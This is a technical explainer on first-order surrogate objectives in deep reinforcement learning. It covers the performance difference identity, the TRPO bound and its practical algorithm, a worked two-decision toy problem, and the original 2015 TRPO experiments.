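# First-order surrogate objectives in deep reinforcement learning: TRPO, PPO and when they are enough

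## The difference in return between two policies, and its first-order approximation

Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) and proximal policy optimisation (PPO) are algorithms for deep reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a neural network learns to make decisions by acting and collecting rewards. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) presented TRPO and used it to train simulated robots to swim, hop and walk. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) presented PPO as a simpler, related method. PPO became one of the most widely used methods in the field, with applications from robotics to language models.

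In each round of TRPO or PPO, the current policy collects a batch of experience, and the algorithm uses that batch to update the policy, which then collects the next batch. The update should maximise the reward that the *new* policy will earn, but the only data available come from the old one. Both algorithms therefore maximise a surrogate objective, which matches the true objective in value and slope at the old policy but becomes less accurate as the policy changes. Most of the debate about these methods is over how much this error matters and whether anything more accurate is worth the extra effort.

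### Policies, returns and advantages

At each time step, the agent (the learner) is in a state s, picks an action a, receives a reward R and moves to a next state. The probability of each next state depends only on s and a. A policy π gives the probability π(a|s) that the agent picks action a in state s. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network computes these probabilities, and training changes its weights, the parameter vector θ.

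The return J(π) is the expected sum of rewards that policy π collects. Usually a discount applies, so that a reward t steps away counts only γ^t times its face value, for some γ at or a little below 1. The value V(s) is the expected return from state s onwards if the agent follows π. The action value Q(s,a) is the same thing if the agent first takes action a and follows π only afterwards. The advantage is the difference between them,

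A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s),

or how much better action a is in state s than the policy's average there. It follows that the advantages in any state average to zero over the policy's own choices. That small fact does most of the work below.

In practice, the advantages have to be estimated. The basic estimate adds up the rewards observed after an action and subtracts a learned approximation of V(s), which makes it noisy but unbiased. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) reduces the noise by also using the learned approximation in place of later rewards, but this introduces bias wherever the approximation is wrong.

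One more definition. The visitation distribution d(s) records how often, with discounting, a policy visits each state: the probability of being in s at the start, plus γ times the probability of being there one step later, and so on. (It is a distribution only loosely speaking, since it adds up to 1/(1−γ) and not to 1. Some authors multiply by 1−γ to fix this, and their formulas carry an extra factor as a result.)

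A toy problem makes all of this concrete, and small enough to check by hand. The agent makes two decisions in a row, each of them 0 or 1. At the end it gets a reward of 1 if the two decisions differ and nothing if they match. There is no discounting. The policy has a single parameter: it picks action 1 with probability θ in every state, whatever has happened so far. The two decisions differ with probability

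J = 2θ(1−θ),

which peaks at 0.5 when θ is 0.5. Let the old policy have θ = 0.4, so that its return is 0.48. The problem has three states: the start, the state after a first decision of 1, and the state after a first decision of 0.

| State | Visits under the old policy | Value V | Advantage of action 1 | Advantage of action 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0.48 | +0.12 | −0.08 |
| After a 1 | 0.4 | 0.60 | −0.60 | +0.40 |
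| After a 0 | 0.6 | 0.40 | +0.60 | −0.40 |

At the start, for instance, picking 1 leads to a state worth 0.60, which is 0.12 above the average of 0.48. The two advantages in any row, weighted by 0.4 and 0.6, must sum to zero.

### The policy gradient

The plainest way to improve a policy is to work out the gradient of J with respect to θ and take a step along it. Sutton, McAllester and colleagues (2000), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, proved that this gradient has a convenient form:

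∇J = Σₛ d(s) Σₐ ∇π(a|s) Q(s,a)

The formula contains no gradient of d(s), even though changing the policy changes which states the agent visits. Q(s,a) already includes everything that follows from action a, including the states it leads to, so the formula accounts for the shift without a separate term. The agent can therefore estimate the whole expression from states it has visited.

Sutton and colleagues also point out that subtracting any function of the state from Q leaves the gradient unchanged, because the action probabilities in each state sum to 1 and so their gradients sum to 0. Subtracting V turns Q into the advantage, which can make estimates of the gradient much less noisy.

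In the toy problem, action 1 is worth 0.60 at the start state and action 0 is worth 0.40, so that state contributes 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.2 to the gradient. The state after action 1 contributes 0.4 × (0 − 1) = −0.4, and the state after action 0 contributes 0.6 × (1 − 0) = 0.6. The total is 0.4. Differentiating 2θ(1−θ) directly gives 2 − 4θ, which is also 0.4 at θ = 0.4.

The formula gives the gradient only at the policy that collected the data. A single update changes that policy, so strictly the agent should then discard the batch and collect another. This can require a lot of data. In the TRPO experiments with a simulated hopping robot, each policy update used a million simulator steps. It is therefore very useful to take a longer step, or several steps, with each batch, but the gradient alone doesn't show how long a step is safe.

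### An exact formula for the difference

Instead of the slope at one policy, consider the whole difference in return between an old policy π and a new policy π′, which can be as far apart as one likes. The performance difference identity states that

J(π′) − J(π) = Σₛ d′(s) Σₐ π′(a|s) A(s,a)

where d′ is the *new* policy's visitation distribution and A is the *old* policy's advantage. In words: send the new policy out into the world, score each of its actions by how much better or worse the old policy would have rated it than its own average, and add up the scores. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, made the identity well known in reinforcement learning, though Wu (2024), in *Advanced policy space methods*, a set of MIT lecture slides, also credits Burnetas and Katehakis with a version from 1997.

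The identity is exact, and its proof is a telescoping sum. The advantage of an action is the expected value of R + γV(next state) − V(current state), where V is the old policy's value function. We sum γ^t times this expression over all time steps t of a trajectory generated by the new policy. Every V term except the first, −V(s₀), appears twice with the same discount, once with a plus sign as the next state's value and once with a minus sign as the current state's value one step later, so these terms cancel. This leaves the discounted sum of rewards minus V(s₀). The expected discounted sum of rewards is J(π′), because the new policy generated the trajectory, and the expected value of V(s₀) is J(π), because both policies have the same distribution of initial states. The expected discounted sum of advantages is therefore J(π′) − J(π).

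*An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO* (Döring, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) proves the identity for episodes of fixed length, the version that fits the toy problem. A new policy with θ = 0.8 has an average advantage of 0.08 at the start, −0.4 after a 1 and +0.4 after a 0. It visits the last two states with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, so the identity gives a change in return of 0.08 − 0.32 + 0.08 = −0.16. The return should fall from 0.48 to 0.32, which matches the direct calculation, 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32.

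Schulman and colleagues point out in the TRPO paper that a new policy whose average advantage is zero or better in *every* state cannot lower the return, however much it changes the visits, because every term in the sum is then non-negative. If the toy policy could choose separately in each state, it would pick 0 after a 1 and 1 after a 0 and collect a return of 1. It can't, because one parameter governs all three states, and raising θ helps after a 0 but hurts after a 1. Neural networks have the same problem on a larger scale, because many states share weights and the advantages are only estimates. An update will therefore make the policy's choices worse in some states, and whether it raises the return depends on how often the new policy visits those states.

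The agent doesn't know d′, because the new policy hasn't run yet. In principle, it can correct for this exactly by taking trajectories from the old policy and weighting each by how much more or less likely the new policy would have been to produce it. The weight is a product of probability ratios, one for each action, where the ratio r is the new policy's probability of the sampled action divided by the old policy's. The weights stay moderate over two actions, but over a hundred, a ratio of 1.1 at every step gives a weight of nearly 14,000, and a ratio of 0.9 gives less than 0.00003. A few trajectories would then dominate the average.

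### The surrogate objective

The surrogate objective, which Kakade and Langford introduced and TRPO and PPO both took over, avoids the problem by ignoring it. It keeps the identity and puts the old policy's visits in place of the new policy's:

L(π′) = J(π) + Σₛ d(s) Σₐ π′(a|s) A(s,a)

The approximation differs from the exact expression only in using d instead of d′. Everything on the right is now either a property of the old policy or a probability that the new network can compute directly. The sum can be estimated by averaging r × A over the state-action pairs in a batch. The ratio r corrects for differences in how the two policies choose actions in each state, but not for differences in which states they visit. Schulman and colleagues write the PPO objective in this form before they add clipping, which removes the incentive to move r too far from 1.

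When π′ is the old policy π, the average advantage is zero in every state, so L equals the true return J(π).

L also has the same gradient as the true return at the old policy, because the average advantage there is zero in every state. Differentiating the exact identity with the product rule gives one term with the change in state visits times the average advantage, and another with the visits times the change in the average advantage. At the old policy, the first term is zero and the second is the gradient of L. Holding the visits fixed therefore introduces no first-order error at that point. The policy gradient theorem likewise has no term for the change in visits.

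L is called a first-order objective because its value and gradient match those of the true return at the old policy. Kakade and Langford consider a new policy that follows the old one with probability 1−α and some other policy with probability α at each step. The change in return is then a term proportional to α, which L gives correctly, plus an error of order α². If that term is positive, a small enough α must improve the return. They warn that at α = 1 "significant degradation could occur".

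The toy problem has precisely this form. With θ as the new parameter, the average advantages are 0.2(θ−0.4) at the start, −(θ−0.4) after a 1 and +(θ−0.4) after a 0. The old visits of 1, 0.4 and 0.6 give

L = 0.48 + 0.4(θ − 0.4),

a straight line that touches the curve 2θ(1−θ) at θ = 0.4.

| New θ | True return J | Surrogate L | Overestimate L − J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 (old policy) | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0 |
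| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.02 |
| 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

A step to 0.5 gives the highest true return, and the surrogate gives the right direction but overstates the gain. At 0.6 the surrogate has risen by 0.08, while the true return is back where it began. At 0.8 the surrogate has risen by a third and the true return has fallen by a third. An optimiser with no limit on its step size would continue to θ = 1, where L reaches its maximum of 0.72. That policy always picks 1 both times and has a return of zero, which makes it the worst possible policy, jointly with "always 0".

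The toy calculation uses exact advantages, so this failure doesn't come from noise, a bad network or poor advantage estimates. Real training adds those errors. Schulman and colleagues state that their theory for TRPO leaves out the error in the estimated advantages, and the first-order match between L and J holds for exact advantages.

Some failures occur however small the steps are. Kakade and Langford describe a chain of states in which two of the three available actions lead away from the goal. With 50 states, a policy that picks actions at random needs about 10^15 steps on average to reach the goal for the first time, and until then any sensible estimate of the gradient is zero. In a second example, with only two states, learning in one state reduces the probability of visiting the other from 0.2 to about one in ten million, and progress stalls on a long plateau. They computed this example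 in the limit of infinitely small steps, where L and J agree perfectly. Progress stalls because the old policy's visits put almost no weight on the state that matters. When a first-order method gets stuck, the surrogate may therefore not be at fault, since even a correct gradient can be nearly useless.

### Why the error is second order

In the table, the gap between L and J is 0.02 for a step of 0.1, 0.08 for a step of 0.2, and 0.32 for a step of 0.4. The gap equals exactly 2(θ−0.4)², and its quadratic growth with step size is not specific to this example.

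Suppose θ moves from 0.4 to 0.8. If only one of the two decisions used the new probability, the return would rise from 0.48 to 0.56, whichever decision it was. The surrogate adds both gains of 0.08 to the original return, giving 0.64. But each gain depends on the other decision keeping its old probability. The new policy changes both together, and both decisions then come out as 1 nearly two times in three.

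This holds in general. An old-policy advantage measures the effect of departing from the old policy once and then returning to it. Averaging over the old policy's visits means the agent also followed the old policy up to that point. So L includes the effect of each departure on its own, but leaves out the effects of interactions between departures.

Schulman and colleagues prove this by having both policies draw on the same random numbers, arranged so that they pick the same action as often as possible. Let α be the largest probability, in any state, that the two policies disagree. This is the total variation distance between their action distributions, a standard measure of how far apart they are, in the state where it is largest. The new policy can be in a different state from the old one at a later time step only if they have already disagreed at least once. For small α, the chance of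 that is roughly α times the number of steps so far. The new policy's average advantage in each state, which L averages over states, is also at most proportional to α, because it is zero when the policies agree. The error scales with the product of these two quantities, so it is of order α². TRPO starts from their explicit version of this bound.

The toy problem illustrates both factors. If both policies use the same random number between 0 and 1 and pick action 1 when it is below θ, the policies with θ = 0.4 and θ = 0.8 disagree when the number is between 0.4 and 0.8, which happens 40% of the time. A disagreement on the first decision puts the agent in the state after a 1 instead of the state after a 0, which changes the new policy's average advantage from +0.4 to −0.4. Multiplying this change of 0.8 by the 40% chance of disagreement gives 0.32, the whole gap in the last row of the table.

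Later work repeats the same two-part argument in new settings. *FERPO* (2026) studies a variant of the problem that also rewards the policy for staying random. It bounds the average advantage and the change in visited states separately, then combines the bounds. *Stabilizing Policy Gradients for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) uses the identity and the surrogate for language models, over episodes of fixed length, but its derivation bounds the average advantage by a constant and so loses one of the two factors that shrink with the policy change. The resulting error term is proportional to the square root of the KL divergence, another standard measure of the distance between two action distributions. For small changes, that square root shrinks in proportion to the policy change rather than to its square. The bound is valid but too loose to show that L has the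 right slope.

The surrogate's error in the gradient matters more in practice than its error in the value, because PPO takes many gradient steps on the same batch. Döring and colleagues prove that, for bounded rewards and suitably smooth policies, the gap between the surrogate's gradient and the true one is at most proportional to the distance between the new parameters and the old. The first step of each round is therefore an exact policy gradient step, and later steps become less reliable as the parameters move away from their starting point. In the toy problem, the surrogate's slope stays at 0.4, while the true slope is 0.4 − 4(θ−0.4). The true slope reaches zero at θ = 0.5, so increasing θ further raises the surrogate but lowers the return.

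With no discounting and no clipping, their general constant grows with the fourth power of the episode length. It bounds the error in the worst problem that meets the assumptions, so it gives little idea of the error in a typical one, which has to be measured.

### Two meanings of "first-order"

The phrase "first-order" causes a good deal of confusion in this literature, because it describes two unrelated things.

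In the sense used so far, "first-order" describes the accuracy of the objective. L matches the return in value and gradient, but not in higher derivatives. *Taylor Expansion Policy Optimization* (Tang, Valko and Munos, 2020) makes this precise by writing each factor in the product of probability ratios as 1 plus a deviation and multiplying out. The expansion has terms with one deviation, terms with two deviations from different time steps, and so on. The terms with one deviation add up to exactly the surrogate of TRPO and PPO, and including the terms with two gives the higher-order objectives that a later section covers.

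"First-order" here means first-order in the policy's probabilities. In the toy problem the parameter is itself a probability, so L is a straight line. With a neural network, the probabilities are nonlinear in the weights, so L is too, and it is not simply the tangent to J in weight space. L includes the curvature that comes from the network but omits the curvature that comes from changes in how often the policy visits each state.

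The other meaning of "first-order" concerns the optimiser, the procedure that maximises the chosen objective. A first-order optimiser, such as stochastic gradient ascent or Adam, uses gradients but no matrix of second derivatives. A second-order optimiser uses a matrix of this kind to decide the direction and length of its steps.

TRPO has a first-order objective, L, but its optimisation method uses second derivatives. It limits each step by the KL divergence from the old policy, and to do so it uses the Fisher matrix, which contains the second derivatives of that divergence. PPO is first-order in both respects. Its clipped objective agrees with L to first order at the old policy, and Schulman and colleagues aimed to match TRPO's reliability "using only first-order optimization". An objective that includes the two-deviation terms could also be optimised with gradients alone.

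OpenAI's *Proximal Policy Optimization*, a page from its Spinning Up tutorial, describes TRPO as a "complex second-order method", while Tang and colleagues list it as a first-order special case of their framework. Both descriptions are correct because they use "order" in different senses. TRPO does not correct the second-order error in L, though a reader who misses this difference could easily conclude that it does.

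The toy problem shows how different the two kinds of curvature are. At θ = 0.4, the Fisher matrix for a single decision is a single number, 1/(0.4 × 0.6), or about 4.2. The Hessian of the return, its second derivative, is −4. If the reward is reversed, so that the agent scores when its two decisions match, the Hessian becomes +4, but the Fisher number stays at 4.2 because it depends only on how quickly the action probabilities change with θ, not on the rewards. TRPO's curvature therefore measures how far the policy has moved and gives no information about where the return stops rising and starts to fall.

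## The case for a trust region measured in KL divergence: TRPO

TRPO keeps the surrogate L, which is accurate only to first order, and limits the second-order error by restricting how much the policy can change. Each update must choose from a trust region, a set of policies close enough to the old one for L to be reliable.

Trust-region methods are older than deep reinforcement learning. appliedAI's online explainer *Natural, Trust Region and Proximal Policy Optimization* describes how, in numerical optimisation, they replace a difficult function with an easier local model, find the model's best point within a limited region, and move there. Applying this to a policy requires choosing how to measure the size of the region and how large to make it.

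### Closeness in behaviour

The error in L arises because the new policy acts differently and so reaches different states. Plain gradient ascent measures a step by how much the network's weights change, but weight changes of the same size can have very different effects on behaviour.

Many simulated robots draw each action from a bell curve. The network outputs the mean, and a separate learned number sets the standard deviation. Suppose an update raises one weight and moves the mean by 0.1. If the standard deviation is 1, the old and new curves overlap almost completely and the robot behaves much as before. If the standard deviation is 0.01, the new mean is ten standard deviations from the old one, and the robot will almost never take the actions it used to take.

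The KL divergence picks up this difference. In a state s it is

KL = Σₐ π(a|s) log(π(a|s)/π′(a|s)),

the old policy's average of the log of the old probability over the new one. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows quickly when the new policy gives little probability to actions that the old policy often takes. For the two robots above, it is 0.005 and 50.

In *A Natural Policy Gradient*, Kakade (2001) objected that plain gradient ascent adds a gradient with units of 1/θ to parameters with units of θ, so changing a parameter's units changes the course of learning. In a small control problem with parameters rescaled by a factor of 10, Kakade found that an update that measured steps by how much they changed the policy's behaviour reached a given cost about a thousand times faster than the plain gradient did.

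Similar behaviour also makes old data useful. *Safe Policy Iteration* explains that one policy's action values give a good estimate of another policy's performance when the two visit similar states, as similar policies do.

### Conservative policy iteration

Kakade and Langford turned this into an algorithm, conservative policy iteration. In each round, a "greedy policy chooser" (in practice, something like a regression on estimated advantages) proposes a policy π′ that favours actions with high advantages. The algorithm doesn't switch to π′ outright. It moves to the mixture that the previous section described,

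π_new(a|s) = (1−α) π(a|s) + α π′(a|s).

For mixtures, Kakade and Langford could put an explicit limit on the second-order error. In the slightly simplified form that Schulman and colleagues use in the TRPO paper, it is

J(π_new) ≥ L(π_new) − 2εγα²/(1−γ)²

where ε is the largest average advantage, positive or negative, that π′ has in any state.

As α increases, L rises in proportion to α and the penalty in proportion to α², so some α gives the largest guaranteed gain. Kakade and Langford scale returns to lie between 0 and R, the largest possible reward. If π′ has an average advantage of 𝔸 over the states that the old policy visits, they set α to (1−γ)𝔸/4R, which raises the return by at least 𝔸²/8R. With γ = 0.99, R = 1 and 𝔸 = 0.1, the agent follows the proposal on one step in 4,000 and gains at least 0.00125. The algorithm estimates 𝔸 from samples and stops when the estimate falls below a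 threshold. If the chooser is accurate to within 0.1, the algorithm stops after at most 7,200 rounds, however many states the problem has.

*Convergence and Sample Complexity of First-Order Methods for Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats Kakade and Langford's algorithm as a case of Frank–Wolfe, a classic method that moves part of the way towards the best point of a linear approximation. When each round uses the α with the best guarantee for that round, as Kakade and Langford do, the number of rounds needed to come within some error of the target grows as 1/error². Steps that shrink roughly as 1/k in round k reduce this to 1/error.

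Mixtures are a poor fit for neural networks, though. A mixture of two networks is not a network of the same kind, so after a hundred rounds the agent would have to store a hundred networks and pick one at random for each action. Schulman and colleagues call the mixture class "unwieldy and restrictive in practice".

### The bound for any two policies

TRPO's main theorem removes the mixture. For any old policy π and new policy π′,

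J(π′) ≥ L(π′) − 4εγα²/(1−γ)²

Here α is the largest total variation distance between the two policies in any state, and ε is now the largest absolute advantage of any single action.

The proof runs both policies on the same random numbers, as the previous section described, so that in each state they disagree with probability at most α. The new policy's average advantage in a state is at most 2αε in size, because actions on which the policies agree contribute nothing on average. By step t, the two runs have disagreed at least once with probability at most 1−(1−α)^t. After a disagreement they may be in different states, where the average advantages can differ by up to 4αε. Multiplying these, discounting and summing over all steps gives

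4εγα² / ((1−γ)(1−γ(1−α)))

and dropping the last α from the denominator, which can only make the expression larger, gives the theorem.

*Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) prints the bound with a 2 in place of the 4. This smaller constant can fail if total variation is defined with its usual factor of one half. In the toy problem from the previous section, with a discount of γ = 0.1 and θ moved from 0.4 to 0.5, the surrogate overstates the return by 0.002, but the bound with a 2 allows an error of only about 0.0015.

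To get from total variation to KL divergence, Schulman and colleagues use the fact that the square of the total variation is never more than the KL divergence. So

J(π′) ≥ L(π′) − C × (largest KL divergence in any state), with C = 4εγ/(1−γ)².

*Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that the guarantee holds whichever policy comes first in the KL divergence, because total variation is symmetric even though KL is not.

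The guarantee of steady improvement takes one more line. Call the right-hand side M(π′). It equals the true return at the old policy, where L is exact and the KL divergence is zero, and it never exceeds the true return anywhere else. If the new policy has a higher M than the old one, then

J(new) ≥ M(new) ≥ M(old) = J(old).

An algorithm that maximises M in every round therefore never lowers the return, provided the advantages are exact. This is an example of minorisation–maximisation, which repeatedly constructs a lower bound that equals the objective at the current point and then maximises that bound.

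This works rather well on the toy problem. The problem has two steps and no discounting, so we can apply the proof without the infinite sum. The largest advantage is 0.6, and only the second decision can follow a disagreement, so the penalty is 4 × 0.6 × α² = 2.4α². The true error is 2α², so the bound is close to exact. Since α is the change in θ, L rises by 0.4α. The difference, 0.4α − 2.4α², peaks at α = 1/12, which moves θ from 0.4 to about 0.483 and the return from 0.48 to 0.499. In later rounds the steps shrink as the slope of L does, and θ settles at the optimum of 0.5.

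### Why the guaranteed steps are tiny

Real problems last much longer than two steps. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, the coefficient is

C = 4 × 0.99 / 0.01² = 39,600.

The penalty coefficient in TRPO's bound is large because it contains the square of 1/(1−γ). A discount of 0.99 gives a horizon of about 100 steps, so the square is about 10,000. One factor of 100 arises because errors add up over the horizon, and the other because disagreements between the old and new policies accumulate over the same number of steps.

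In the most favourable case, every change to the policy has the largest available advantage, and L can rise by at most 2α per step, or 200α in total. The guaranteed gain, 200α − 39,600α², peaks at about α = 0.0025 and falls to zero at about α = 0.005. At the peak, a policy that chooses between two actions with equal probability would shift one of them from 50% to 50.25% in one update, while a shift to 51% would have no guarantee. The tighter expression from the middle of the proof extends the guarantee only to α = 0.01. Nearly all problems have weaker advantages, so their permitted steps are smaller still. As γ approaches 1, C grows without limit and the permitted step shrinks to zero.

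In the favourable case, improvement is guaranteed only up to a KL divergence of about 0.000026. TRPO's standard limit is 0.01, about 400 times larger. *Approximate Next Policy Sampling* (2026) cites measurements in which TRPO and PPO held the average KL divergence at about 0.05, and estimates that this is at least 20 times too large to guarantee improvement. The two estimates rest on different assumptions, but under either one the theorem doesn't cover the steps people take in practice. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows that the problem gets worse when language models generate long text, as a later section discusses.

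### A bound on the average

There is another gap between the theorem and anything one could compute: α is a maximum over all states, and a batch contains only the states that the old policy happened to visit. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, narrowed it with a bound that uses the average divergence over the old policy's states:

J(π′) ≥ L(π′) − (2γε′/(1−γ)²) × (average total variation)

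where ε′ is the largest average advantage, in absolute value, that the new policy has in any state. Since ε′ also shrinks as the policies come together, the error is still of second order.

From this they derive a worst case for a TRPO step. Suppose the update limits the average KL divergence to δ and finds the best L it can. The old policy satisfies the limit, so L can't go down, and the return can fall by at most

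√(2δ) γε′/(1−γ)².

*Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) had already derived a worst-case bound for TRPO in the same way. Achiam and colleagues present the result as a justification for a previously heuristic trust region. This is partly right, because the quantity that TRPO limits now appears in a theorem. But with δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the bound allows a loss of 1,400ε′. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no return can exceed 100, so the bound rules nothing out unless ε′ is below about 0.07. And ε′ is still a maximum over all states, including states that the batch doesn't contain.

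### From the theorem to a usable algorithm

TRPO departs from its own theory, as Schulman and colleagues acknowledge. The theory calls for maximising M, which is L minus C times the KL divergence, but C makes the steps far too small. A smaller coefficient would allow larger steps, but they found it hard to choose one robustly. The PPO paper adds that no single value works well across problems, or even throughout training on one problem. TRPO therefore maximises L subject to a hard limit, KL ≤ δ. The limit is easier to set because a given δ allows roughly the same amount of policy change across problems and throughout training. OpenAI's tutorial page on TRPO recommends small values such as 0.01 or 0.05.

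TRPO also limits the average KL divergence over the visited states instead of the maximum, because a separate constraint for every state is impractical. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) cites a finding that TRPO keeps the average within its limit while the maximum is several orders of magnitude larger. Finally, TRPO uses estimated advantages, and its theorem does not account for the error in those estimates, as Kakade and Langford's analysis does.

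Replacing the penalty with a limit changes both the size of the steps and what determines it. A penalised update stops where the penalty for more divergence would outweigh the further gain in L, so it takes short steps when there is little to gain. An update with a hard limit normally goes all the way to the limit. *Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient* (2025) criticises TRPO for this, arguing that the practical algorithm attempts the largest possible step when in theory it should take the smallest.

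Some researchers would also replace the KL divergence with total variation. *Fibration Policy Optimization* (2026) uses total variation throughout because the derivation naturally produces it. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a total variation limit is better because, with matching thresholds, it admits every policy that the KL limit admits and more, so the best available lower bound is at least as high. That is true, but the KL divergence is smooth near the old policy, and the algorithm can compute and use its curvature there. Total variation involves absolute values, so it is not differentiable at the old policy, where the update begins.

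### The update, step by step

TRPO begins by collecting data with the old policy. In the "single path" version, the agent runs whole trajectories and records the rewards that follow each action. In the "vine" version, it returns to selected states along those trajectories, tries several actions from each state and runs a short rollout after each one, using the same random numbers to make the comparison fair. Vine gives much less noisy advantage estimates for the same number of sampled action values, but it needs many more simulator calls and must be able to return to any state, which isn't possible with a physical robot.

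The algorithm then simplifies both parts of the problem. It replaces L with a straight-line approximation, whose slope g is the ordinary policy gradient. It replaces the average KL divergence with a quadratic,

KL ≈ ½ ΔᵀFΔ,

where Δ is the change in the parameters and F is the Fisher matrix. The quadratic has no linear term because the KL divergence is at its minimum, zero, when nothing has changed. (These are the second derivatives that make TRPO's optimiser second-order, while its objective remains first-order.)

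The best direction for the simplified problem is F⁻¹g, the natural gradient, which Kakade had introduced to reinforcement learning. It moves the parameters further in directions that hardly affect behaviour and less far in those that affect it a lot. Kakade proved that, for a common family of policies, a long enough step along the natural gradient leads to a policy that always picks the best action, as judged by a linear fit to the action values, whereas a long step along the plain gradient guarantees only a better-than-average action.

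Kakade also tested the natural gradient on the two-state problem from the previous section, in which learning in one state makes visits to the other so rare that progress stalls. The plain gradient scales the learning in each state by how often the policy visits it. The natural gradient cancels this factor when the policy has separate parameters for each state. The plain gradient was ahead at first but then got stuck, and the natural gradient reached the optimal policy about ten million times sooner. In Tetris, the natural gradient did far better than the plain gradient, though on a smaller board the plain gradient eventually caught up.

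Computing F⁻¹g directly is out of the question for a large network. TRPO's Atari policy had 33,500 parameters, which is small by current standards, and its Fisher matrix would have had more than a billion entries. TRPO uses the conjugate gradient algorithm, which solves Fx = g for x without ever writing F down. It only needs to multiply F by one vector after another, and automatic differentiation can compute each of these Fisher-vector products for about the cost of a gradient. Schulman and colleagues found ten products to be enough. They also computed them on a tenth of the batch, which brought the total down to roughly the cost of one extra gradient. (Cheaper approximations to F exist, and a later section discusses them.)

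With the direction x in hand, TRPO sets the length so that the quadratic estimate of the KL divergence exactly equals δ:

Δ = √(2δ/(xᵀFx)) x.

Both approximations can be wrong at that distance, so the last stage is a line search. TRPO computes the actual L and average KL divergence at the proposed point, and shortens the step repeatedly until L has improved and the KL divergence is within the limit. Schulman and colleagues report that without the search, the algorithm occasionally took large steps that caused "a catastrophic degradation of performance". According to OpenAI's page, the search usually accepts the full step, so it is mainly a safeguard.

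In the toy problem, g is 0.4 and F is 1/0.24, or about 4.17, so the natural gradient is 0.096. With δ = 0.01, a step of 0.069 takes θ from 0.4 to about 0.469. The actual KL divergence there is 0.0097, which is below δ, and L has risen to 0.508, so the line search accepts the step. The true return rises from 0.48 to about 0.498.

In the next update, the limit permits a step of about 0.071 from 0.469. L is still rising, so TRPO takes the full step to 0.540, and the return drops slightly, from 0.498 to 0.497. The slope now has the opposite sign, so the following step goes back to 0.469, and the policy keeps alternating between the two sides of the peak for as long as δ stays fixed. The line search can't prevent this because it checks L, not J. The penalised version, whose steps shrank, settled at 0.5. The loss here is trivial, but it happens with exact advantages and with every condition of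 the practical algorithm satisfied, so TRPO as people run it has no guarantee of monotonic improvement.

As appliedAI describes, a standard trust region method compares the actual improvement with the predicted one after each step. If the actual improvement falls too far short, the method rejects the step and shrinks the region. If the prediction was accurate, it enlarges the region. TRPO doesn't make this comparison and never enlarges its region. In reinforcement learning, the comparison requires extra sampling, because the actual improvement can only be measured after the new policy has collected its own batch, and that batch is noisy.

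### The 2015 experiments

Schulman and colleagues tested TRPO on three simulated robots (a swimmer, a one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker) and on the simpler task of balancing a pole on a cart. All runs used δ = 0.01. The robots' policies were small networks with 364 to 8,206 parameters. The hopper and walker each trained for 200 updates, with a million simulator steps per update.

In results averaged over five runs, both versions of TRPO solved all four tasks and found the best solutions of any method tested. The most informative comparison was with natural gradient, which steps in the same direction as TRPO and differs only in using a fixed penalty coefficient, rather than a KL limit, to set the step length. Schulman and colleagues tried coefficients a factor of three apart and kept the best. Natural gradient did well on the two easier problems but never learned a gait that moved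 the hopper or walker forward. Balancing in place was enough to score −1 on those tasks. This is decent evidence for setting each step by its effect on behaviour, but weaker evidence for the improvement theorem, because the steps were far outside the range the theorem covers.

"Trust Region Policy Optimization" also tested a version that constrained the maximum KL divergence instead of the average, but this was feasible only on the cart-pole task, where the policy had six parameters. That version learned somewhat more slowly and otherwise behaved much the same. The result gives some support for using the average, but a policy with six parameters has little room to change drastically in one state while hardly changing on average.

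The Atari experiments used the same method with images as input. Schulman and colleagues ran each version once per game and warn that scores varied substantially from run to run.

| Game | Human | Deep Q-learning | UCC-I | TRPO, single path | TRPO, vine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 7,456 | 4,092 | 5,702 | 1,425 | 859 |
| Breakout | 31 | 168 | 380 | 10.8 | 34.2 |
| Enduro | 368 | 470 | 741 | 535 | 431 |
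| Pong | −3.0 | 20.0 | 21 | 20.9 | 20.9 |
| Q*bert | 18,900 | 1,952 | 20,025 | 1,974 | 7,733 |
| Seaquest | 28,010 | 1,705 | 2,995 | 1,909 | 788 |
| Space Invaders | 3,690 | 581 | 692 | 568 | 450 |

The better of the two TRPO runs beat deep Q-learning, which learns action values instead of a policy, on four of the seven Atari games, sometimes by very little. It lost badly on Beam Rider and Breakout. UCC-I, which combines tree search with supervised learning, had the highest score of the three methods on every game. Vine used four times as many simulator steps per update as single path but scored lower on four games. TRPO's scores were respectable for 2015, though they don't show that it was the best way to play Atari. Its achievement was that one general method could learn both to walk and to play Atari from pixels.

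*Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (2020) found that the standard PPO code contained many optimisations that TRPO lacked, which complicates comparisons between the two algorithms. A later section examines this problem.

### What TRPO costs

Schulman and colleagues report that a TRPO update takes only slightly more computation than a gradient, but this relies on computing the Fisher-vector products on a tenth of a large batch. On the full batch, those products would take more than 90% of the computation. *Beyond Euclidean Clipping* (2026), which is about training language models, says that the constrained optimisation adds significant overhead and makes TRPO hard to scale. TRPO also takes only one step before the agent must collect new data.

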